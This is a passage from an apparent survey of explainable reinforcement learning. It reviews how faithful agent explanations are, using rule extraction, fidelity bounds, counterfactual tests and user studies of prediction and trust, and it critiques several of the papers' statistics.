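Only one substitute, writing the agent's policy by hand, supplies the true reason for an action. Zhang and colleagues did this with Search and Rescue. It tests the method that generates the explanations, but it doesn't check any explanation of a trained agent. A person who writes a policy also uses concepts that already have names, such as "unexplored room", so a sentence can always express the true reason, but a trained network may respond to a pattern that has no name.

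Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three agents to play Crafter. One received extra reward for diamond-related achievements, one received extra reward for a larger inventory, and one was penalized for attacking monsters. These agents are real networks, so the test is more realistic. However, the designers know only what they rewarded, which can differ from what an agent learned, as it did with the coin-seeking agent.

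A researcher can also ask a reader to predict the agent's behaviour from the explanation, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, a language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the state and the action the explanation implies the agent will then take. A program makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions, so the model's opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the score.

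The reader may know the answer without the explanation, though. Kim and colleagues also explained classifiers trained on three familiar datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly above the team's method at 0.70. One dataset, COMPAS, concerns whether defendants reoffend, and the language model could guess that prior crimes would matter. When the team removed that feature and retrained the classifier, the language model's score on COMPAS fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The predictions also depend on what the explanation claims, so an explanation that makes a few safe claims gets an easier test than one that describes the whole policy.

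The easiest substitute is to have a language model score the explanations. In the Crafter benchmark, explanations that a language model wrote without tools scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 0.14 on the prediction test. The prediction score barely changed when the model reread its draft and removed doubtful parts.

A judge does better when it can compare the explanation with a record of what the agent did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reports that language-model judges capture faithfulness to an agent's log "at least partially" if they receive a structured version of the log. Zhang and colleagues' judge had a true account of each step, but it only ranked the explanations, so a false one could come first if the others were worse. Without the true account, a judge that expects rescue robots to rescue would probably mark down the correct explanation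 of a Search robot.

### Turning the sentences into rules

Terra and colleagues check explanations without asking anyone to read them. A sentence such as "I move on when a room is unexplored" suggests that the robot will move on whenever that condition holds. They turn this suggestion into a rule and test it:

1. Collect the conditions that the explanations give for each action, and write each as an if-then rule.
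2. Give each rule a weight, the share of logged states meeting the condition in which the agent took that action. If a room was unexplored in 50 states and the robot moved on in 40 of them, the weight is 0.8.
3. For each state in the log, add up the weights of the matching rules for each action, and choose the action with the highest total.
4. If no rule matches, use the rule whose condition is nearest to the state.
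5. Compare the chosen actions with the ones the agent took.
6. Let the rules run the task in place of the agent, and record the reward.

Suppose the log holds 100 of the engineer robot's decisions. The rules match 90 of those states and choose the robot's action in 72 of them:

coverage = 90 / 100 = 0.90

agreement where covered = 72 / 90 = 0.80

agreement overall = 72 / 100 = 0.72

A developer could raise agreement where covered by deleting all but the safest rules. If the remaining rules covered 30 states and got 29 right, agreement where covered would be 0.97, but overall agreement would be only 0.29. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) calculates fidelity as overall agreement. If the nearest rule predicted the action correctly in four of the ten states the original rules don't cover, Terra and colleagues' accuracy would be 0.76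 rather than 0.72.

Accuracy can also be high when the rules never predict a rare action. Suppose the engineer moved on 90 times and cleared rubble 10 times. The rule "always move on" would score 90% but never predict clearing. Terra and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of the agent's uses of an action that the rules reproduce. Averaged over the two actions, recall here would be only 50%. Their F1 score combines recall with precision, which is how often the rules are right when they choose an action.

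### How the rules performed

The table shows results with two levels per measurement and thresholds fitted to the data, averaged over the other settings the team tried. The team compared the rules with the log, then ran ten episodes for each setting in the three open environments.

| Environment | States no rule covered | Agreement with the agent | F1 | When the rules ran the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
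| CartPole | 2.1% | 74.0% | 72.7% | About 15% of the highest reward in the tests |
| LunarLander | 6.8% | 49.0% | 35.5% | Negative reward |
| MountainCar | 0.0% | 81.8% | 59.9% | Reached the top in some episodes |
| Mobile network | 2.2% | 78.2% | 55.8% | Tested separately, for a few settings |

In CartPole, the rules agreed with the agent on three steps out of four, yet the pole soon fell when they controlled the cart. Terra and colleagues explain that each state follows from the last, so a few wrong actions in critical states can ruin an episode. Mistakes do less harm in MountainCar. With five levels per measurement, agreement rose to 91.6% and F1 to 86.9%, and the average episode ended after 69% of the time allowed. Adjusting the thresholds reduced the average to 63%.

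In the simulated mobile network, the team compared several sets of rules with the RL agent that tilts the antennas:

| Who tilts the antennas | Agreement with the agent | F1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 59.3% | 10.88 |
| Rules from Autonomous Policy Explanation | 72.0% | 60.2% | 10.54 |
| Rules with six levels | 78.9% | 69.5% | 9.94 |
| Rules with six levels, adjusted to raise F1 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 10.10 |
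| The RL agent | | | 11.08 |

The rules that agreed least with the agent got the highest reward, 98% of the agent's. The differences are small and the simulations took a lot of computation, so the order may be partly due to chance. The comparison also doesn't include a score for antennas that are never moved, which would show how good 98% is. Still, agreement with the agent and success at the task are clearly different measurements.

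Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, shows why they can differ. He rewrites trained agents as lists of rules that a computer can run, and proves that the reward the rules lose depends on where they disagree with the agent:

reward lost = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s)

The sum runs over the states in which the agent and the rules choose different actions. d(s) is the share of its time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and A(s) is how much better it is to take the agent's action there and then return to the rules than to follow the rules throughout. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two sets of rules each disagree with the engineer 10% of the time, so both have a fidelity of 90%. If the first set disagrees only about which way to walk round an empty room, and loses 0.1 points each time, it loses 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 points in total. If the second disagrees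 only when a victim is within reach, and loses 5 points each time, it loses 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 points in total.

High fidelity guarantees very little unless one also knows where the disagreements fall. Garrido-Merchán's worst-case limit on the loss is 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward possible in one step and ε is the rate of disagreement. With γ at 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the limit is 200R. This equals the gap between the best and worst scores any policy could have, so 99% agreement alone does not rule out even the largest possible loss.

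Good performance doesn't show that the rules match the agent either. Garrido-Merchán lets a program edit the rules and keeps any edit that raises the reward. When he stopped the agent's training early, the edited rules outscored the agent in all 15 runs of a small key-and-door task, partly because they no longer copied its behavior.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

A set of rules can match every decision in the log and still give the wrong reason, because two policies can behave identically while depending on different things. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same expert, each from a different random starting point. They then used a model checker, a program that works through the states a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically on the task. Some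 of these networks differed in which features of the state influenced them most. After a change to the environment, combining such networks could work better than using one of them, which shows that they no longer always chose the same actions.

Any explanation drawn from behaviour on the original task would be the same for all those networks and would match the log equally well. The networks behave differently only in new situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within five squares of the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. The rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" would agree on nearly every step of the training log, so neither would match the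 log much better than the other.

Readable versions of a single agent can differ in the same way. Garrido-Merchán turned an agent trained on an 8 × 8 grid into nine rules about relations between objects, and into decision trees that used exact grid coordinates. The rules and trees matched at that size, but on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids the rules scored about 0.95 and 0.99, close to the agent, while the trees scored zero.

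A useful test therefore needs situations in which the candidate reasons predict different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such game levels "distinguishing". It also checks that agents still play competently on the other levels, so that an agent that plays badly is not mistaken for one with the wrong goal. For the engineer, a distinguishing state might have rubble to the east in a room the robots have already explored.

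If the log contains no such state, a developer can create one. Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims and runs up to three tests on each uncertain claim. Suppose the draft claims that a Crafter agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. If a test is inconclusive, FAX omits the claim or words it as uncertain.

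On 41 questions, this raised the prediction score from 0.17 for the same process without tests to 0.46, though more than half of the predictions still failed. The benchmark also grades explanations much as FAX checks them, by changing the state and running the agent, which probably favours FAX. The approach requires access to the agent and a state that a program can edit, so an operator who has only the log can't use it.

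Changing the state may also test only part of a sentence. If the explanation is "The engineer went east because that room is unexplored, so that the team finds all the victims first," marking the room as explored tests the reason but not the purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a similar problem with machine-written descriptions of language models, in which a clause can go untested.

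### What drives the answer and what drives the explanation

A language model uses the same network to answer a question and then explain its answer, so researchers can compare what influenced each. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for more than 85,000 decisions on multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, using two small Llama models.

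For each answer, they estimated how much every word of the question influenced it. They did the same for the explanation, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If five words rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the explanation, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

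The real scores were much lower, averaging between 0.11 and 0.22 when the team measured influence with LIME, which alters the input and measures how the output changes. With layer integrated gradients, which calculates influence from inside the network, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.46. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its best explanation, that wind fills sails, scored 0.25, and its worst, which was about calm seas, scored 0.08. Correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same alignment, so a correct answer did not indicate that the explanation matched it.

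The team then trained the models on pairs of explanations, one well aligned and one badly aligned. On one dataset this raised the average for the larger model from 0.18 to 0.21, with little effect on accuracy. Training on the well-aligned explanations alone lowered it to 0.11, apparently because the model needs the contrast. Three annotators rated the explanations about equally plausible before and after training on pairs, with averages of 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3.

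The main weakness is how influence is measured. Training with one measure mostly failed to improve the score on another. The two measures gave the same explanation the top score out of five only about 20% of the time, as often as two random picks would match. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different notions of influence. If so, a developer has to know which notion is right before an alignment score can show that an explanation is faithful.

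Admoni's doctoral outline treats alignment as a formal version of faithfulness. The 2025 paper makes the narrower, safer claim of self-consistency, meaning that the answer and the explanation draw on the same evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the objection that many tests of free-text explanations do not check whether the same internal computations produce the answer and the explanation.

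A developer could adapt the comparison to the engineer by ranking the parts of the state by their influence on its step and checking whether the sentence mentions the top ones. If rubble strongly influenced the step and the sentence mentioned only unexplored rooms, that would be a useful warning sign. The method fits more directly when the agent is itself a language model that reports on its own work.

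### When is an explanation faithful enough?

Zhang and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, which is right for some uses. A network engineer who checks each recommended tilt before carrying it out may need only a rough idea of what the agent usually does. If the rules match the agent's behavior 80% of the time, she only has to take a second look at an unexpected recommendation, and she can reverse a one-degree tilt.

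The reply fails when the few disagreements are the most harmful ones, as they were in CartPole. It also fails when the operator wants to change what the agent does, not just predict it. Suppose she needs the engineer robot to clear a pile of rubble now. She has read that it leaves rubble alone while rooms remain unexplored, so she marks the remaining rooms as explored on its map. The robot will turn to the rubble if that is the real reason. But if it was following a fixed route, it will keep walking, even though the explanation may have predicted every step until then. A developer who relies on an explanation to repair an agent takes the same risk.

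Someone also has to measure how well an explanation fits the agent's behavior, because readers may like one that fits poorly. In interviews after Zhang and colleagues' user study, some participants acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but liked it at least as much as the better one, reasoning that it could be true of some other policy.

Terra and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by replacing the agent with the rules when the rules perform well enough. The rules then make the decisions, so an accurate statement of them gives the real reason for each decision. In the mobile network, this would reduce the reward by between 2% and 10%. Replacing the agent is much harder for demanding tasks. Garrido-Merchán proves that rules based on thresholds can copy a network as closely as one likes, but that the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of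 measurements. Five measurements, each divided into ten levels, could require about 10,000 rules, which would be as unreadable to an operator as the network itself.

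## What do people understand after reading an explanation, and which form serves them best?

Readers can learn nothing, or something false, from an explanation that matches the agent's log. Researchers can test understanding by giving people a task that they can do well only if they understand the agent, such as predicting its next move or working out why it failed. Many studies instead ask people whether they understood, which is quicker, but people's ratings of an explanation often don't match how well they perform with it.

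### Predicting the next move

Zhang and colleagues ran a performance test with 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of the rescue robots and predicted what one would do next. They then read an explanation, marked anything they thought was wrong, and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations from a decision path and others from logged examples. A template produced a third kind by listing the tests on the path, and a human expert wrote the rest. The robots followed the hand-written policies, so none had been trained by RL.

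The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio of 4 means the odds are four times as high. Suppose people predict the robot's move correctly 30% of the time without help. Their odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 4 would raise the odds to about 1.7, or 63% correct, and an odds ratio of 14 would raise them to about 6, or 86% correct.

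People did significantly better with the decision-path explanations than with any of the alternatives except the expert's. It is unclear how much better, because the main text and the appendix match the same three odds ratios to different comparisons:

| Decision-path explanations compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
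| Explanations from logged examples | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The order affects whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The paper reports no direct test of this, but dividing one odds ratio by another gives a rough answer. With the main text's figures, the odds ratio for logged examples against no explanation is 4.0 / 14.2, or 0.28. The people in the example above would drop from 30% correct to 11%, so these explanations would do real harm. With the appendix's figures, the ratio is 14.2 / 18.1, or 0.78, and they would drop to 25%, a difference well within the margin of error.

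The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without help before each explanation they read, so the comparison with no explanation rests on the most data and should have the smallest standard error, as the figure of 14.2 does. It would also be odd if the template, which lists the actual tests on the path, made people's predictions much worse than no explanation did. So there is no good evidence that explanations written from logged examples harmed predictions, and no sign that they helped.

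Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their explanations performed about as well as the expert's, but their evidence is too weak to show this. In 16 cases, a person predicted correctly with one kind of explanation but not the other. The p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and a significant result would have required at least 13 to 3. Either kind of explanation could have a sizeable advantage that a study this small would miss.

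The instructions matter too, because the slides told participants to predict the agent's next move "according to the explanation". If the explanation is that the engineer is heading east for an unexplored room, a reader can answer correctly by repeating it, without forming any idea of how the engineer behaves in general. Knowing the next move is enough for an operator who has to decide whether to intervene in the next few seconds, but a correct answer doesn't show that she could predict the robot in a building where she has no explanation.

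### What readers miss

The tutorial warned participants that explanations could be wrong and showed them an example that said the medic was going to rescue a victim, whom the medic then walked past. Even so, whether participants marked a statement as false was not significantly associated with whether it was false. The odds ratio was 1.62 and, given its standard error, values from about 0.26 to 10 are compatible with the data.

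Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. A range that wide does not rule out some ability to spot them, but the students in the study showed no sign of it, even though they had been told to look for errors and had nothing else to do. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a busy operator to do better.

False statements didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of people's predictions, but they could still matter for other decisions. A mistake about rubble on the far side of the building rarely affects the engineer's next step, though it would affect an operator who used the same sentence to decide where to send the medic.

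The participants also compared explanations in pairs and clearly found the decision-path explanations more helpful than the template. They had no significant preference between the decision-path explanations and those written from logged examples, though they predicted far better with the decision-path explanations. They preferred the expert's text to the decision-path explanations, but did not predict significantly better with it. A developer who relied on preference alone would therefore have seen no reason to replace the explanations written from logged examples. Generosity may partly explain the gap between preference and prediction, since some participants were content with explanations they knew did not fit the robot.

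### Finding the cause of a failure

Operators often want an explanation because something has gone wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) tested whether explanations help people find the cause, this time with agents trained by RL.

Singh and colleagues used agents that learned a world model, and added a reverse world model, which estimates an earlier situation from a later one and the action that led to it. They trained both models on the same recorded experience, with the order of events reversed for the second. If a user wanted the agent to act differently, the forward model predicts the result of the action the user wanted. The reverse model then produces a picture of the situation in which the agent would have expected to take that action. The explanation is the difference between this picture and the real scene.

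The team recruited 70 people online through Prolific and randomly assigned 37 to see these pictures and 33 to go without. Both groups watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that nobody could rely on knowing how to make coffee. The researchers had trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, then altered the kitchen so that the agent would struggle. Participants saw four snapshots from each video and had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

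| Change to the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The people who saw the pictures took no longer, at about three and a half minutes per video in both groups. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, so the results supported all four of the team's hypotheses. (Trust rose although everybody had just watched the agent fail four times.)

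This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the study combines trained agents, random assignment and a question with a right answer. But participants were asked what had changed in the kitchen, and the pictures showed the kitchen as the agent expected it to be. They could answer by comparing two images, without knowing anything about how the agent makes decisions. The researchers also made sure that one of the four snapshots came from the moment when the agent went off course, which an operator would have to find herself.

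The explanations were pictures, so the study does not show how well sentences would work. A sentence such as "I expected the microwave to be here" might carry the same information and would be easier to read aloud over a radio, but it would give the listener nothing to compare.

The fourth row is the most worrying. The recipe did not need the missing object, but the agent had learned to depend on it, and even with pictures only about a quarter of people worked this out. The others presumably looked for a cause that made sense for someone making coffee. An RL agent may respond to something a person would ignore, as the agent in the coin game may have responded to the wall beside the coin. Accurate explanations are most valuable in such cases, but these also seem to be the cases where readers are least prepared to understand them.

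### Recognising an agent from a description

A policy summary should let a reader recognise the agent it describes. Admoni and colleagues tested this with the summaries that SySLLM writes from an agent's captioned log. They recruited 200 native English speakers through Prolific and analysed the answers of 192. The three agents acted in the door-unlocking world. Two had learned by RL, one with a wide view and one that saw only the nearest squares, and the third chose its actions at random.

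Each participant received summaries of the three agents, one at a time. Each summary came with three videos of about 20 seconds, and the participant had to pick the one that showed the agent described. Half the participants read SySLLM's text summaries, and the others watched video summaries made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method that picks out important moments from many episodes. Anyone who got all three right earned an extra pound.

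Both the people who read text summaries and those who watched videos did better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups was not significant for any of the agents. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, with p-values between 0.3 and 0.42. According to the abstract, the text summaries "match or surpass" the videos. The results don't show that they surpass the videos, and they support "match" only loosely, because a study can fail to find a difference that exists. Still, matching the videos is a fair result for text, since a person who has watched one video can compare it directly with another, while a reader has to imagine what a description would look like in motion.

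For the short-sighted agent, readers were significantly more confident in their choice than viewers, but not significantly more accurate. Most participants had also preferred the text when they compared the two forms earlier in the session, so here too preference was a poor guide to performance.

Their comments suggest a reason. One participant called the information in the text summary "objective", and contrasted it with the video, which each viewer has to interpret. Another believed that the text revealed code the agent was using, such as a rule to turn right at every wall. But GPT-4 Turbo had written the summaries from captions of what the agents did, without access to their networks. The participant had mistaken the model's interpretation, which may well have been a good one, for a fact about the agent's program. Viewers know they are interpreting a video, but readers may not notice that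 a confident paragraph is also an interpretation.

### Several agents at once

The operator in the rescue example supervises two robots and has to understand how their work fits together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, wrote explanations for teams of RL agents in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. As a result, no single log records the order of the whole team's actions.

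Their method merges the agents' separate records into a diagram of which task must come before which. If the engineer cleared a pile before the medic could treat the victim under it, the diagram fixes that order. If the two worked on unrelated tasks, it leaves the order open. A program then answers questions through templates, much as Autonomous Policy Explanation does, but it uses "must" for conditions that the diagram settles and "may" for those it does not. One answer might be:

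> The engineer must clear the rubble in the north room before the medic can treat the victim there. The engineer may also need to clear the corridor.

The team ran two studies with people recruited through university mailing lists, and paid bonuses for correct answers. In the first, 20 people answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always came before another. The average score was 4.25 out of 6 with summaries from the new method, and 3.1 with a baseline that showed a separate flowchart for each robot.

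Separate charts can mislead even when each one is accurate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a team completes 100 missions:

| What the robots did | Missions |
|---|---|
| Engineer north, medic south | 40 |
| Engineer south, medic north | 35 |
| Both south | 25 |

The engineer went south in 60 missions and the medic in 65, so a chart of each robot's usual behaviour would show both going south. But going south together was the rarest of the three plans, so an operator who saw both charts would misunderstand how the team behaves, even though each chart was accurate.

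In the second study, 21 people used written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. They got significantly more right with the new method for all three types of question, by more than twice the usual spread in the data. The gap probably reflects the baseline as much as the method. The baseline adapted Hayes and Shah's approach to each agent separately, joined the results, and left out conditions that were merely possible, even though participants had to predict which tasks could happen. Neither study included a group without explanations, so the results show that one kind of explanation works better than another, but not how much people learn from either.

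Answers hedged with "may" got higher ratings for reliability and trust, and people took no longer to use them, although Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had worried that hedged phrases lower people's confidence in a system. The hedged answers were also usually shorter, among other differences, so we can't tell how much the word itself affected the ratings. Hedged answers can also list too many possibilities to plan around. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method produced 153 possible conditions for its "when" answers and no certain ones.

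### How much detail?

Findings on the length and detail of explanations seem to conflict. People wanted more detail in the Frogger experiments but less in an experiment with underwater vehicles.

Ehsan and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for two studies of the rationales written by their network, which had learned from players' remarks. In the first, 128 people watched the frog make five moves and rated three rationales for each: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that the researchers had chosen as the best. Half the participants saw the network's short rationales, based on the squares near the frog, and half saw its longer ones, based on the whole board. Participants rated both kinds above the random remarks and below the chosen ones. They gave the chosen remarks lower ratings when these appeared beside the longer rationales than beside the short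 ones, so they were apparently judging each rationale relative to the others shown with it.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the short and long rationales directly:

| Question | Preferred the short rationale | Preferred the long rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

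Many participants said the longer text showed an agent that planned ahead. One wrote that it "thinks about future steps" and expected the agent with the short text to make more mistakes. But the frog made the same moves in both cases, and human players had chosen them, so the difference in perceived foresight came from the text. If an RL agent looked only a few squares ahead, a detailed rationale would make it seem more far-sighted than it was. Neither study tested whether people could predict anything, so their preference for detail is not evidence that it helped them understand.

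A minority preferred the short rationales because it would be easier to find a mistake one step at a time.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, varied the explanations that their chat interface gives to operators of underwater vehicles. They collected reasons from an expert's commentary, which they call the "speak-aloud" method, and arranged them in a tree, with general reasons near the top and details further down. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upward, the program compares the tree with the mission's state and history and lists the reasons that remain possible, each with high (above 80%), medium, or low (below 40%) confidence.

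The study does not describe the vehicles as RL agents. The final sentences come from templates because the customers, who include the military and energy companies, dislike unpredictable wording.

The tree let the team vary the number of reasons and the amount of detail in each one separately. They recruited 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers, and put seven in each group. Everyone watched the same three missions with a different version of the chat:

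| Version | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 | 68% |
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 | 72% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher for understanding than either alternative. The most detailed version had the highest trust score, but the differences in trust were not significant. The groups were small, and each person rated the explanations after each of the three missions, so there were fewer independent opinions than answers. The team also measured how well people thought they understood the vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings may reveal little about actual understanding.

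The two results are compatible because the readers and tasks differed. The Frogger participants were members of the public who knew nothing about the agent, so detail gave them context they lacked. They watched single moves in an easy game and could take as long as they wanted. The vehicle experts already knew why a vehicle might need a GPS fix, so spelling out the reason only gave them more to read while they followed missions on another part of the screen. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they compare their result with a 2013 study of song recommendations, in which people without special training did best with full detail.

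"Detail" also meant different things. In Frogger it meant a wider view of the board and a longer plan, while for the vehicles it meant a fuller explanation of the same reason. Both groups may have wanted explanations that covered more possibilities, with only the crowdworkers needing more words for each.

For the engineer's ambiguous step east, several brief reasons would have a further advantage. A program that has to give one reason must choose between exploring and going to the rubble. With a list, it could write:

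> The engineer may be going to explore the room to the east (medium confidence) or to clear rubble further on (medium confidence).

This is less satisfying than a single confident sentence, but it accurately tells the operator what she can determine from the log and what to watch for.

### When to explain, and who asks

Which explanation works best can also depend on when the operator asks, because the system receives more data from the vehicle as a mission goes on. In the second underwater mission, the user asked the same question twice, and the most likely reason changed between the two answers. People who had seen all the possible reasons at the start could see a different one become the most likely. People who had seen only the likeliest reason saw the system replace one explanation with another. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this may account for that group's lower trust score.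 An early explanation should therefore include the alternatives, while a later one can give only the likeliest reason.

Yet by the third mission, the group that received a single detailed reason scored highest on understanding how the vehicles work. The team suggests that such explanations might suit less urgent situations, where an operator can build up knowledge over several missions. The group had only seven people, so this result is tentative.

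The kind of question an operator asks also matters. In a 2009 study by Lim and colleagues, cited by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, explaining why a system did something improved both understanding and trust, while explaining why it did not do something else improved only understanding. An operator who asks why the engineer didn't clear the rubble is often thinking of overruling it, and she needs to understand its decision more than she needs to trust it. A developer who wanted only trust would have a reason to neglect such questions.

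The underwater system answers only when asked, which spares the operator a constant stream of messages but requires her to know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, ran into this problem with an AI planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to meet stated goals rather than learning by trial and reward. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so if the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match. An algorithm finds the conflict, and language models translate the question and the answer.

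In a pilot study, people without technical knowledge often struggled to think of questions. They used the explanations less than the team had intended, and their questions covered a narrow range. The team then added a language model that suggests relevant questions at each step, partly because being free to ask anything can be a burden.

An operator in a collapsed building has less time to think of questions than a parent planning an afternoon. If it never occurs to her that the engineer might ignore radio calls, she won't ask about it, and the explanations she does ask for may not mention it. A list of suggested questions would help only if the person or model that wrote it included one about radio calls.

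## Do explanations raise trust?

Explanations sometimes raise the trust that people report, but the evidence is thinner than many researchers claim, and few studies can show whether the extra trust was deserved. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking participants to rate statements such as "I am confident in the agent", often on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaging the answers. As the coffee-making study showed, this average can rise even among people who have just watched the agent fail.

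### What a trust questionnaire can show

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to watch the engineer robot with or without explanations, and otherwise treat both groups alike. If the group with explanations gives clearly higher ratings, the explanations changed how much trust people report. To learn whether that change was an improvement, the researchers also need an agent that deserves less trust. These ratings, out of 5, are invented:

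| Robot | No explanations | Fluent explanations | Revealing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable engineer | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Faulty engineer | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The fluent explanations raise trust by 0.8 for both robots, so people distinguish the robots no better than before. The revealing explanations leave average trust almost unchanged (2.8 instead of 2.9), but people now trust the reliable robot much more than the faulty one. Testing only the reliable robot would make both kinds of explanation look successful, the fluent kind slightly more so. Even a large rise in trust would not show calibration unless the study also compared situations where that robot does well with situations where it does badly.

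### A game agent with graphs and a narrative

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an RL agent that plays Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well only on boards almost identical to those it had trained on. The agent's average score fell when the team removed one enemy, which suggests that it used the enemies as cues for its own moves. Viewers would be unlikely to guess this, because the agent appeared to hide until enemies had passed.

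The team's interface added a graph, a short narrative and a set of "what if" scenarios to the video of the game. The graph showed the gap between the reward the agent's network predicted and the total reward the agent went on to collect over the rest of the game. (If the network predicted 8.1 points and the agent went on to collect 5, that step would add 3.1 to the error.) It also showed how far the current state was from the nearest state in the training data, measured in the network's internal representation. The narrative described the graph in words. The scenarios showed whether the agent would still score more than 75% of its usual average if somebody altered the board.

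This is useful information about a brittle agent. But the prediction error depends on the rest of the game, so an operator could not know it while the agent was still playing.

Eighteen people, split into two groups, watched three agents in 12 videos, with or without the extra information. They then filled in questionnaires:

| Average rating, out of 5 | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
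| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The abstract claims a significant increase in both, but the results section reports that the difference in trust was not significant. The p-value for trust also matches a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and an effect of 0.7 points would be large.

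The comparison has other problems. The group with explanations received about 15 minutes of training, with many examples and time for questions, while the other group received less than five. Two of the eight trust statements and all four acceptance statements were about the interface rather than the agent, so people who had seen only a video had little reason to agree that the interface was a useful aid.

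One trust statement was "I am able to judge when I should trust and not trust" the agent. Someone who learned from the interface to distrust the agent on unfamiliar boards would agree with this more strongly, which would raise their trust score. The statement is a good one to include, but averaging it with the others hides how people responded to it.

The three agents had each trained on a different version of the board, so the team could have compared trust in stronger and weaker agents. But they report only one trust score for each group, so readers can't tell whether trust rose for both kinds of agent. In a separate task, participants predicted how well each agent would do from 36 still frames, and those with explanations did only slightly better. Even if the explanations did raise trust, they did little to help participants tell when an agent would succeed.

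### Knowing when the agent works

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, asked people directly whether they knew when an agent would work. Their system, LangXRL, identifies what influenced a decision by hiding one object at a time from the agent. If a self-driving car brakes with 90% probability when it can see a pedestrian and 20% when LangXRL hides the pedestrian, the pedestrian strongly influenced the decision.

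The program repeats this over time to build an influence graph, which links objects at one step to the objects they affect at the next. It then traces the strongest path to the decision, and from the decision to the object that the decision affected most. A template turns the result into a sentence:

> I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian.

The first half is based on a real test of the agent, which is an advantage over sentences learned from players' remarks. The second half is weaker because the program finds an effect of braking and the template presents that effect as a purpose.

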